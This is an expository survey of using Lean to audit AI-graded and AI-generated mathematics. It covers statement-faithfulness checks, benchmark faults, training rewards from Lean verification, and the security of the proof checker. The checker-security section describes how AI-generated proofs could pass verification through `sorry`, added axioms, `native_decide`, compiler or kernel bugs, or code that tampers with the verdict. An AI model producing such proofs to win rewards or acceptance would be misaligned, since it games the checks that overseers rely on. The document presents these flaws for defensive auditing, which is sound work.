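When a proof attempt fails, either the answer is wrong or the model has written a correct argument badly in Lean. *MAGENTA*, by Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), is a problem-solving system that tries to tell these cases apart. One model proposes an answer, a second translates the problem and answer into Lean, and a third tries to prove the resulting statement. If the proof fails, an "error judge" model reads the solution, the Lean code and the error message. If it attributes the failure to the Lean code, the prover tries again with the same answer; otherwise, the first model has to solve the problem again. In one AIME 2026 problem, the first solution contained π<sup>7</sup> instead of π<sup>6</sup>, an error that changes to the Lean code could not have fixed.

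This process raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on 93 competition problems from 74% to 100%. Leang and colleagues also tried discarding the error messages and making fresh proof attempts, which solved 29 of the 30 problems from AIME 2026. The original answer to the remaining problem was wrong, so it could not be proved.

For an audit, the error judge's opinion is useful but not conclusive, because it comes from a language model. If the judge attributes the error to the Lean code, the auditor should give the prover more attempts. If it attributes the error to the mathematics, the auditor should look for a proof of the negation or of a different answer. The auditor also has to keep the original answer fixed, whereas *MAGENTA* can replace it.

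A separate "statement judge" checks each translation before the proof search begins. Leang and colleagues ran the system on AIME 2026 with and without this check:

| | Problems with a machine-checked proof | Proofs of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the statement judge | 19 of 30 | 0 |
| Without it | 11 of 30 | 5 |

Without the check, 45.5% of the proofs supported a wrong answer, even though Lean had accepted them all. The number of proofs also fell, probably because many bad translations were impossible to prove. The sample is small, but it shows that a proof is good evidence about the original problem only if someone has checked the translation.

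The number of translation attempts also affects coverage. One translating model produced an acceptable statement for every AIME 2026 problem within six attempts. Another covered only about 68% of the problems in six attempts and needed about 120 to cover the rest, so an audit using that model would have left about a third of the problems unknown if it had stopped at six.

### Using Lean to settle votes in training

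Developers sometimes train a model on problems that have no answer key. They can instead sample several responses and reward the most common answer, but this can teach the model to repeat a common mistake. *JURY-RL* uses Lean to check the most common answer before rewarding it.

Suppose four of eight responses give answer A, three give B and one gives C. If Lean verifies A, the four A responses get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it doesn't, the system slightly penalizes A and redistributes the reward among the others according to how common they are. In the paper's example, each A response gets −0.025, each B response +0.108 and the C response −0.225. The rewards therefore still vary within the group, which GRPO needs to learn from it. Checking only one answer per problem saves time, though on new problems it still added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step.

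Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 problems and tested them on nine benchmarks. For the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores were:

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 43.9 |
| Lean check, with redistribution if there is no proof | 43.9 |
| Lean check, with no reward if there is no proof | 43.2 |
| Model judge | 41.6 |
| Most common answer | 41.4 |
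| Lean check, but rewarding the most common answer if there is no proof | 34.2 |

The Lean check matched the answer key and beat the judge by about two points. Rewarding unproved answers as if they were correct (last row) was worse than not using Lean, perhaps because the answers that Lean could not verify included most of the common mistakes. Redistributing the reward made little difference for this model compared with giving none, though it helped the smallest model more.

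On the training problems, the Lean check had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for the judge. About 15% of the answers it verified were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the translation, not the kernel. In a separate measurement late in training, Lean verified the most common answer for 70.7% of problems, but that answer was correct for only 67.9%. The pipeline is accurate enough to be a useful reward, but it would need a better check on its translations to serve as a gold reference.

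### Checking a written proof step by step

Anyone auditing a grader of written proofs has to check each step of the original argument. Proving the theorem another way is not enough, because a true theorem can have a flawed proof.

*LeanSide*, by Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), checks proofs for students in a university linear algebra course. The system first splits a proof into its smallest claims. It turns each claim into a separate Lean statement that includes the problem's assumptions and anything the student has introduced so far, such as a new variable. A prover then tries to prove each statement. If it proves them all, the system checks whether together they prove the theorem. This last check can reveal a proof that contains no false steps but stops too early.

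Experts reviewed 137 proofs from the study. Of the 56 that were fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to pass 27% of them. It rejected only 4% of correct steps (40 of 1,020), but one rejected step is enough to fail a proof, and the proofs had about eight steps on average. If each of eight correct steps has a 4% chance of rejection, the chance that at least one is rejected is 1 − 0.96<sup>8</sup>, or 28%, and it would be higher for longer proofs.

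Some rejected steps used an unusual method that the prover was not set up to handle. The system relied on a fast model and a library of ready-made results for the expected solutions, because students needed quick feedback. In others, the student left out something a human reader would assume, such as the dimensions of a matrix.

The translation can also hide a student's mistake. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions often didn't match and the statement didn't compile in Lean. The translating model then sometimes added the missing transpose, despite instructions to preserve errors. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of the 117 wrong steps and 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. An auditor therefore has to compare each formal step with the original, especially when the first translation failed to compile.

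Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built *LeanPRM*, a collection of 10,634 proofs with a label on every step. A model writes each sentence of a proof together with the matching Lean code, so there is no need to translate finished proofs. The model never sees Lean's response, so its genuine mistakes remain. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect". A second model then decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code, and tries once to repair the code. This method works for building training data, but an auditor usually has to grade proofs that came without Lean code.

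To test the labels, the researchers gave 100 proofs to Claude Opus 5 without showing it the labels, and it gave a usable verdict on 99. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Opus then judged 30 failing steps from each of several categories. In the categories where the second model had attributed the failure to the Lean code, Opus judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound. *LeanPRM* excludes proofs with these failures. But it keeps those with supposed mathematical errors, and in each of the two largest categories of these, Opus judged 13 of 30 steps sound. A large minority of the "incorrect" labels may therefore be wrong, although Opus could have missed some real errors.

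The labels were still useful for training. A small model trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on an older set of human labels reached 60.3%. The test proofs came from the same process as the first version's training data, which favours that version, but it also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

In both projects, Lean's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections:

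| | Accepted, but judged wrong | Rejected, but judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| *LeanPRM*, whole proofs before filtering | 1 of 52 (2%) | 20 of 47 (43%) |
| *LeanSide*, faithfully translated steps | 1 of 981 (0.1%) | 40 of 134 (30%) |

The prover never checked the one wrong step that *LeanSide* accepted, because the system had mistaken it for a fact the student was repeating. The second row leaves out steps with unfaithful translations. If all 22 wrong steps among them had passed, about 2% of the accepted steps would have been wrong.

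Acceptance by Lean is stronger evidence than rejection, because an accepted step comes with a proof that the kernel has checked, while a rejection may mean only that the prover failed to find one. If Lean accepts a proof that the grader rejected, and the translation is faithful, the grader is probably wrong. Someone needs to look at the failing step when Lean rejects a proof that the grader accepted.

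Some rejections are more informative than others. In one *LeanPRM* proof, a step equates two algebraic expressions, but one coefficient is wrong. Lean's `ring` command, which expands both sides and compares them, could not prove them equal. It can normally prove any true identity built from addition, subtraction and multiplication, so its failure is good evidence of a mistake. The auditor can confirm the mistake by finding numbers for which the two sides differ.

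## Checking that the formal statement matches the problem

Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so an auditor needs separate evidence that the statement is faithful to the original problem.

Unfaithful formal statements can distort an audit in either direction. If a statement is too weak, Lean may accept a proof of a wrong answer, and the audit will miss the error of a grader that accepted it. If the translation turns a correct answer into a false statement, the prover may prove the negation, and the audit will count the grader's acceptance of correct work as an error.

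### Common faults

Most of the examples here come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026). The simplest fault is a missing hypothesis, an assumption the translator left out. In one olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false.

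A translator can also drop part of the conclusion. In a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, the solver must prove an inequality about triangles and determine when equality holds. Some widely used Lean versions include only the inequality, so a prover can get full credit without determining when equality holds.

Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. One problem concerns an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption could therefore never hold, and a model proved the theorem in a few lines without doing any of the intended mathematics. Assuming instead that no positive number below N is a period fixes the fault.

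Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives a value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined or would compute differently:

| Expression | Value in Lean | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, in the natural numbers | 0 | Differences that should be negative disappear |
| 1/0 | 0 | "x/x = 1 for every real x" is false, because 0/0 is 0 |
| 1/2, in the natural numbers | 0 | The smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 is 9 instead of 5 |
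| √−1, in the real numbers | 0 | An expression with no real value gets one |

In one problem, a quantity on day t is t² − 12t + 180, and the question is on which of the first six days it equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version made t a natural number, so 4 − 24 became 0, the quantity became 180, and a prover could refute the correct answer.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems, swaps two variables in its formula for the solutions of an equation, so even a perfect translation of it would be false.

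### An audit of five benchmarks

In an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings. The researchers count 398 of these as mechanically proven faults, for instance because a checker found a counterexample or derived a contradiction from the hypotheses.

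| Benchmark | Versions | Warnings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 773 | 36 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 149 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing these numbers by the number of problems would not give an error rate. The seven versions of miniF2F contain largely the same problems, so the audit can count one fault several times. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. In a sample of 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers labelled by hand, 13 were false. Half of the proven faults (199) are facts that ProverBench files assert as axioms. But the checkers don't detect most faults of meaning, such as a missing equality case, so the true number of faulty statements could be higher or lower than the count.

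The version of a benchmark matters too. Depending on the version, miniF2F has between 0 and 13 proven faults, and this detail is often missing from papers that use the benchmark.

Correcting the faults raised provers' scores in some cases and lowered them in others. After the researchers repaired 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. But pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, whose editors had strengthened statements that were too weak. These effects can partly cancel out, so a benchmark can be faulty even when its overall scores look plausible.

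### Static checkers and searches for contradictions

The check that requires the least computation is static checking, which looks for risky patterns without trying to prove the theorem. For example, when a static checker finds a subtraction a − b in the natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and issues a warning if it can't. Static checkers give the same result every time, but they don't compare the formal statement with the original problem.

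A check that takes slightly more work searches for a counterexample to the statement or tries to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool that does both. It also drops each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. For example, the statement that n − m + m = n for natural numbers needs the hypothesis m ≤ n. Without it, the tool finds the counterexample n = 0, m = 1, because Lean computes 0 − 1 + 1 as 1. If a theorem holds without one of its hypotheses, a reviewer should ask whether the original problem includes that assumption.

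Che and colleagues tested these searches on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness. Here, precision is the share of flagged statements that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful statements that the tool flags.

| What counts as a flag | Statements flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradiction | 47 | 0.96 | About 5% |
| The same, or an unnecessary hypothesis | 85 | 0.88 | 8% |

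Even the two apparent mistakes in the first row may be labeling errors, since both statements are false when n is 0. But the searches missed more than 90% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the missed statements were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original, and nobody can detect that without reading the original. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence that a statement is faithful.

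Contradictions in the hypotheses can also be too subtle for a quick search to find. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a check that replaces a proved theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

This check found an error in a statement about the zeros of a special function. The source lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version listed them in order of real part. No such list can exist, because it would need a zero with the smallest real part, and some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Lean had accepted the proof, and every model judge in the study had rated the statement as faithful.

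### Numerical checks

If a theorem makes a claim about numbers, a program can test it at sample points. Mei and Douglas translate each suitable Lean statement into a Python calculation, choose points where the statement should hold, and compare the two sides.

One statement claimed a bound on an error for every suitable function. For e<sup>z</sup>, the bound would require a constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z, which fails when 0 < |z| < 1/C. The model judges approved the Lean version because it accurately translated the false problem, and only the numerical check flagged it.

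In a set of graduate-level problems called Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct. Experts found defects in all 41, mostly in the source problems. The check was less reliable on statements from research projects, where 4 of its 12 flags were false alarms caused by mistakes in connecting Lean's functions to Python's.

Numerical checks don't work on definitions, limits or infinite sums. They can also miss a statement that fails only at isolated points, or one that covers too few cases, since every case it does cover may be true.

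### The two-answer test

Suppose 12 candies are shared so that each child gets 4, and the problem is to find the number of children, which is 3. A faulty translation into Lean might require only that the answer divide 12, omitting the condition that each child gets 4. Lean would then accept a proof that 3 satisfies the statement and another that 6 does. Since the problem has only one answer, the two proofs show that the translation is wrong.

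In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (October 2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues turned this into an automatic test. They leave the answer blank in the formal statement and give a prover the correct answer and seven wrong ones. They trained the prover to look for proofs that work for more than one answer. The test flags a statement if Lean accepts two different answers.

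They tried it on translations of competition problems by three openly available models:

| Formalizer | Statements with at least one proof | Flagged | Flagged share of those with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, 7B | 43.7% | 6.5% | 15% |
| StepFun, 7B | 42.9% | 5.2% | 12% |
| Goedel, 32B | 50.6% | 4.5% | 9% |

The last column matters most for an audit, because a statement without a proof can't lead to a wrong verdict of "proved". The problem was much worse on hard questions. For AIME 2025, 20.3% of the statements had a proof and 12.2% were flagged, so about 60% of those with a proof were certainly wrong.

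A stronger formalizer, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better, and the test flagged only 11 of 626 problems (1.8%). In a related experiment with the same formalizer, about 1% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong, compared with 15% for *JURY-RL*.

Many flagged statements had contradictory hypotheses. One problem defines a special operation ⊗ on complex numbers and includes the condition z ⊗ z = z² + 40. The translation used ordinary multiplication, which turns the condition into 0 = 40, so every answer became provable.

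The test is easy to interpret, but it catches only some faults. A wrong translation may have exactly one answer, or the prover may fail to find a second answer. The test also doesn't apply to problems with several correct answers or to theorems with no answer to fill in.

### Back-translation and model judges

A language model can compare the Lean statement directly with the original problem. Another method is back-translation, in which one model translates the Lean code alone into English and a second model compares the translation with the original problem. The first model never sees the original, so the original can't influence its translation.

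Model judges find far more faults than mechanical searches, but they also raise more false alarms. In *ProofPatch*, a judge flagged 87% of the unfaithful statements. Its precision was 0.91 on textbook exercises but only 0.51 on graduate-level statements, where 38 of its 78 flags were wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six specific types of fault, and the best precision was 0.30. That task was harder because assigning a real fault to the wrong type also counted as a false positive.

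*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on Lean versions of whole textbooks. Some theorems had extra assumptions, and some definitions covered only part of the original. One theorem concerns matrices of any size, but the Lean code proves it only for sizes 1 to 7. Two of the researchers reviewed 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected a faithful statement because it misinterpreted a convention in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

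Mei and Douglas combined a direct judge, back-translation, and the numerical and vacuity checks, and rejected a statement if any of them found a fault. The table compares this with using GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

| Statements | Accepted statements that are wrong: combined / judge alone | Correct statements flagged: combined / judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% / 15.7% | 45.1% / 17.6% |
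| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% / 4.4% | 38.4% / 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% / 14.8% | 14.7% / 8.0% |

The combination let through fewer wrong statements but flagged many more that were labelled correct. Some of those labels were mistaken. In Beyond Compilation, experts found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms among the flagged "correct" statements. The special-function statements came from the researchers' own project and included its past errors, so the result in the first row may be too favourable.

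### Expert reading

Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof hundreds of pages long. An expert can check the statement and use Lean to check the proof.

Experts also make mistakes when they check formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the Lean version of a textbook exercise as faulty because it omits an assumption they call essential, that the vector space has finite dimension. But the Lean version is a true, more general theorem, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement even in infinite dimensions.

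An expert's approval can also become outdated, because a statement changes meaning when someone changes a definition it uses. Che and colleagues simulated reviews of 12,898 theorems and then applied real changes to Mathlib. Their tool sent 118 back for another review, including 78 whose statement text had not changed. An auditor should therefore record which versions of Lean and its libraries the expert used when reviewing the statement.

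### Buzzard's tests for "checked in Lean"

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask when someone says that a theorem "is checked in Lean", in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

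Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof, but it still compiles.

Other statements are much harder to read. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem when the statement was written, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine the meaning of its theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since a random mistake in such a precise classification would probably make it false,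 but it can't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

The Lean code may also prove a different result from the paper's. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the code's main result is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

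Compiling the code can take more computing power than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines were too much for Buzzard's own computer, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The last question has become easier to answer because Lean now includes a command that rechecks a proof with several kernels, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

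*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The most common failure was a mismatch in meaning, with 13 statements on the site's pages claiming more than the files proved.

### Does OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof match its Lean proof?

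Even when the formal statement matches the problem, a Lean proof doesn't show that a written proof is correct, because the two may use different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The flawed proof used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. An auditor who relied only on Lean would have marked the flawed proof as correct.

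They then examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model formalized it in another 17. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they dispute whether the code also verifies the written paper.

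One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds a function and its first m derivatives in terms of another function, F. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it uses m + 5. The paper and the Lean code also use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure.

Despite the mismatch, the bound written in Lemma 8.6 seems to follow from the paper's own argument, though Lean has not checked it. The paper's proof writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. With m + 4 derivatives, the remaining terms are no larger than a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. Their sum over all pairs is finite because the power is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative to get a fourth power, which is more than it needs.

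Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, but they don't claim that it is wrong. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations fail in practice.

Three days after their paper appeared, Hales (2026) included Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force in a list of formalized theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This is compatible with their criticism, which concerns the written argument rather than the theorem Hales listed. Buzzard's first question is also only about whether the theorem statements match.

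When auditing a grader of written proofs, an auditor should therefore count any step that Lean proved in another way as unchecked.

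## Securing the proof checker

A faithful statement is useful only if Lean has actually checked a proof of it. This matters especially when Lean's verdicts are the reward in training, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including files it accepts only because of a bug. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which trick the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

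### What an auditor has to trust

| Component | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Sets the rules of valid proof | The rules could contradict each other |
| Kernel | Checks every step against the rules | A programming mistake could let an invalid step through |
| Axioms | Supply facts that a proof may use without proving them | An added axiom could assume the result |
| Surrounding program | Translates the file into steps for the kernel, and supplies the kernel's memory and arithmetic | It could report success without using the kernel, or corrupt the kernel's data |
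| Machine | Stores the files and runs the check | Submitted code could alter Lean, its libraries or the verdict |

The last row matters because a Lean file can run programs on the computer that compiles it. Buzzard, writing for the Xena Project, describes putting Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can do to the rest of the computer, before trying to compile it. Without a sandbox, AI-generated code could in theory delete all of a user's files.

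### Why a file that compiles may prove nothing

Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry` in place of the missing part. For example, a user can state the false theorem that `sorted(xs)[-2]` solves the second-largest task and give `sorry` as the proof. The file still compiles, with only a warning. If the `sorry` is instead in an earlier theorem that the main proof relies on, Lean's editor marks the main theorem as proved.

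A file can also declare the desired result as an axiom and then cite it. To detect both problems, an auditor can use the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows a `sorry` as `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound`: related items become equal when a definition groups them together.
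- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any type that has one.

Some proofs depend on long calculations, which Lean's kernel can do, but slowly. `native_decide` is faster because it runs the calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the result. The auditor then has to trust Lean's whole compiler, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that faults in compiled code have led to proofs of `False`, from which any statement follows. Each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom to the list of axioms the proof depends on, so the auditor can reject it. The right verdict is then "unknown" rather than "wrong", because an honest proof may also use this shortcut.

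An auditor should also check that Lean compiled the right file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists this check because a project can compile without errors while leaving out the file that contains the main proof. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI-generated files often restate the theorem incorrectly, and that plain compilation accepts them too.

Lean's warnings about incomplete proofs can also fail. The command `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that would complete a proof. Before Lean 4.20.0, released in June 2025, a bug in the program surrounding the kernel could make `apply?` report success without the usual warning about `sorry`, even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. One was for a miniF2F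 problem and two were for PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

### A safe procedure

The auditor should keep the statement, and the model should supply only a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a good example. Its benchmark consists of 68 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, checks the submissions.

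| Step | In *FrontierMath Erdős* | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a trusted copy of the statement | The researchers hold their own copy of each conjecture | The model editing the statement |
| Compile the submission in isolation | Only the proof's source text leaves the model's environment. Comparator compiles it in a sandbox, in a second environment with a clean copy of Lean. Neither environment has network access | Altered copies of Lean, and code that tampers with the verdict |
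| Compare the statements | The statement and every definition it uses must be identical to the trusted copy | Proofs of a different or trivial statement |
| Limit the axioms | Comparator allows only the standard three | `sorry`, added axioms and `native_decide` |
| Replay the proof | Comparator sends the whole proof through the kernel again | Theorems that never passed the kernel |
| Run independent kernels, in current versions | The official kernel remains trusted | Bugs in the official kernel |

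The first step protects the statement from changes but doesn't show that it was faithful to begin with. Bloom therefore reviewed the 18 conjectures that an AI pipeline had translated. The other 50 came from an open-source library of formalized problems.

An older tool, SafeVerify, makes similar checks. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used it to grade attempts at 492 conjectures about integer sequences, then rechecked the submissions from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with Comparator. The number of solved conjectures fell from 147 to 144. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

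These checks take time. Xin and colleagues built a lighter one that compares statements and axioms but does not replay everything through the kernel. By median time on 1,000 real requests, it was about 10 times as fast as SafeVerify and 99 times as fast as Comparator. A developer could therefore use the lighter check as the reward in training and Comparator as the gold reference for a sample of the same proofs.

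### The kernel bugs of July and August 2026

Replaying a proof through the official kernel doesn't help if the kernel has a bug. The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean that contained no `sorry`. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

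The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) traces it to the kernel's handling of nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a helper definition. That definition could omit parts of the original type, which the kernel then never checked. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura's team posted a fix an hour later, and the kernel now checks the parts it used to skip.

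Nanoda did check them, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so the disproof passed only an older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. The table's first row comes from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). According to its *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the next two bugs could get past Comparator unless the auditor also ran an independent kernel. The last three appear in its *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

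| Fixed in | What failed | Results from other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | A check for stray variables in some definitions | Comparator was safe |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | A check on nested data types (the Collatz bug) | An old version of nanoda accepted the disproof |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | A test for whether some types are logical statements | Nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Comparisons of expressions, whose results could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught it |
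| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Another test for logical statements | Nanoda accepted the bad proof too; a third kernel, lean4lean, is probably unaffected |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Memory management in the surrounding program | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

AI models helped find most of these bugs. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three after using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that those three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for untrusted proofs but not for people compiling their own work.

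The August patch also addressed a fault in GMP, the outside library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Old versions of GMP could cause wrong results in rare cases, so Lean now requires a newer version.

### Do independent kernels help?

Two days after the Collatz bug became public, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. To allow a second check, Lean also has to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson objects to carrying this burden when the second checker may turn out to be faulty too.

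Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for nested data types. Isabelle derives such types outside its kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the derivation can't make the kernel accept a contradiction.

De Moura drew a different lesson from the case, noting that the disproof needed a bug in each of two programs and that an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped it. When OpenAI's tools found more mistakes in the official kernel soon afterwards, nanoda caught all of them.

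Those results partly answer Paulson's objection. Independent kernels do catch errors, although the known examples come from people searching for bugs, not from normal use. But later in August, nanoda accepted another bad proof, and this time the official notes don't mention a separate bug in nanoda. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, separate kernels can fail together, so an auditor should use several that share as little code as possible.

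The two approaches are also compatible. Lean's developers are adding more kernels and simplifying the rules that every kernel has to implement.

### What Lean 4.35.0 added

Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, made independent checks much easier to run. De Moura describes a new command, `lake check`, which exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel with extra memory protection that stops if it detects corrupted memory instead of returning a wrong answer.

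Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems, there is a structure in set theory in which they all hold. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of `False`, provided that set theory is consistent and the computer runs the program correctly. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche's guarantee still depends partly on that kernel. Con-leche is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

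A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche behave differently from the program described in the proof. Con-ron reduces this risk. It is a Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept an invalid proof.

`lake check` rechecks a project's own theorems. To compare a submission with a trusted statement, an auditor should run `lake comparator --paranoid`, which the Lean Language Reference recommends for any proof that might be malicious. The auditor still has to trust Lean's logic, Comparator, the sandbox and the statement, and assume that no bug affects every kernel at once.

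Some Lean projects already have more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to libraries that large.

### How large is the risk?

For most audits, an unfaithful statement is a much bigger risk than a kernel bug. The wrong answers that Lean verified in *JURY-RL* came from translation errors, not the kernel. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the `apply?` bug accounted for three known proofs, while the benchmarks' statements and axioms had 398 proven faults.

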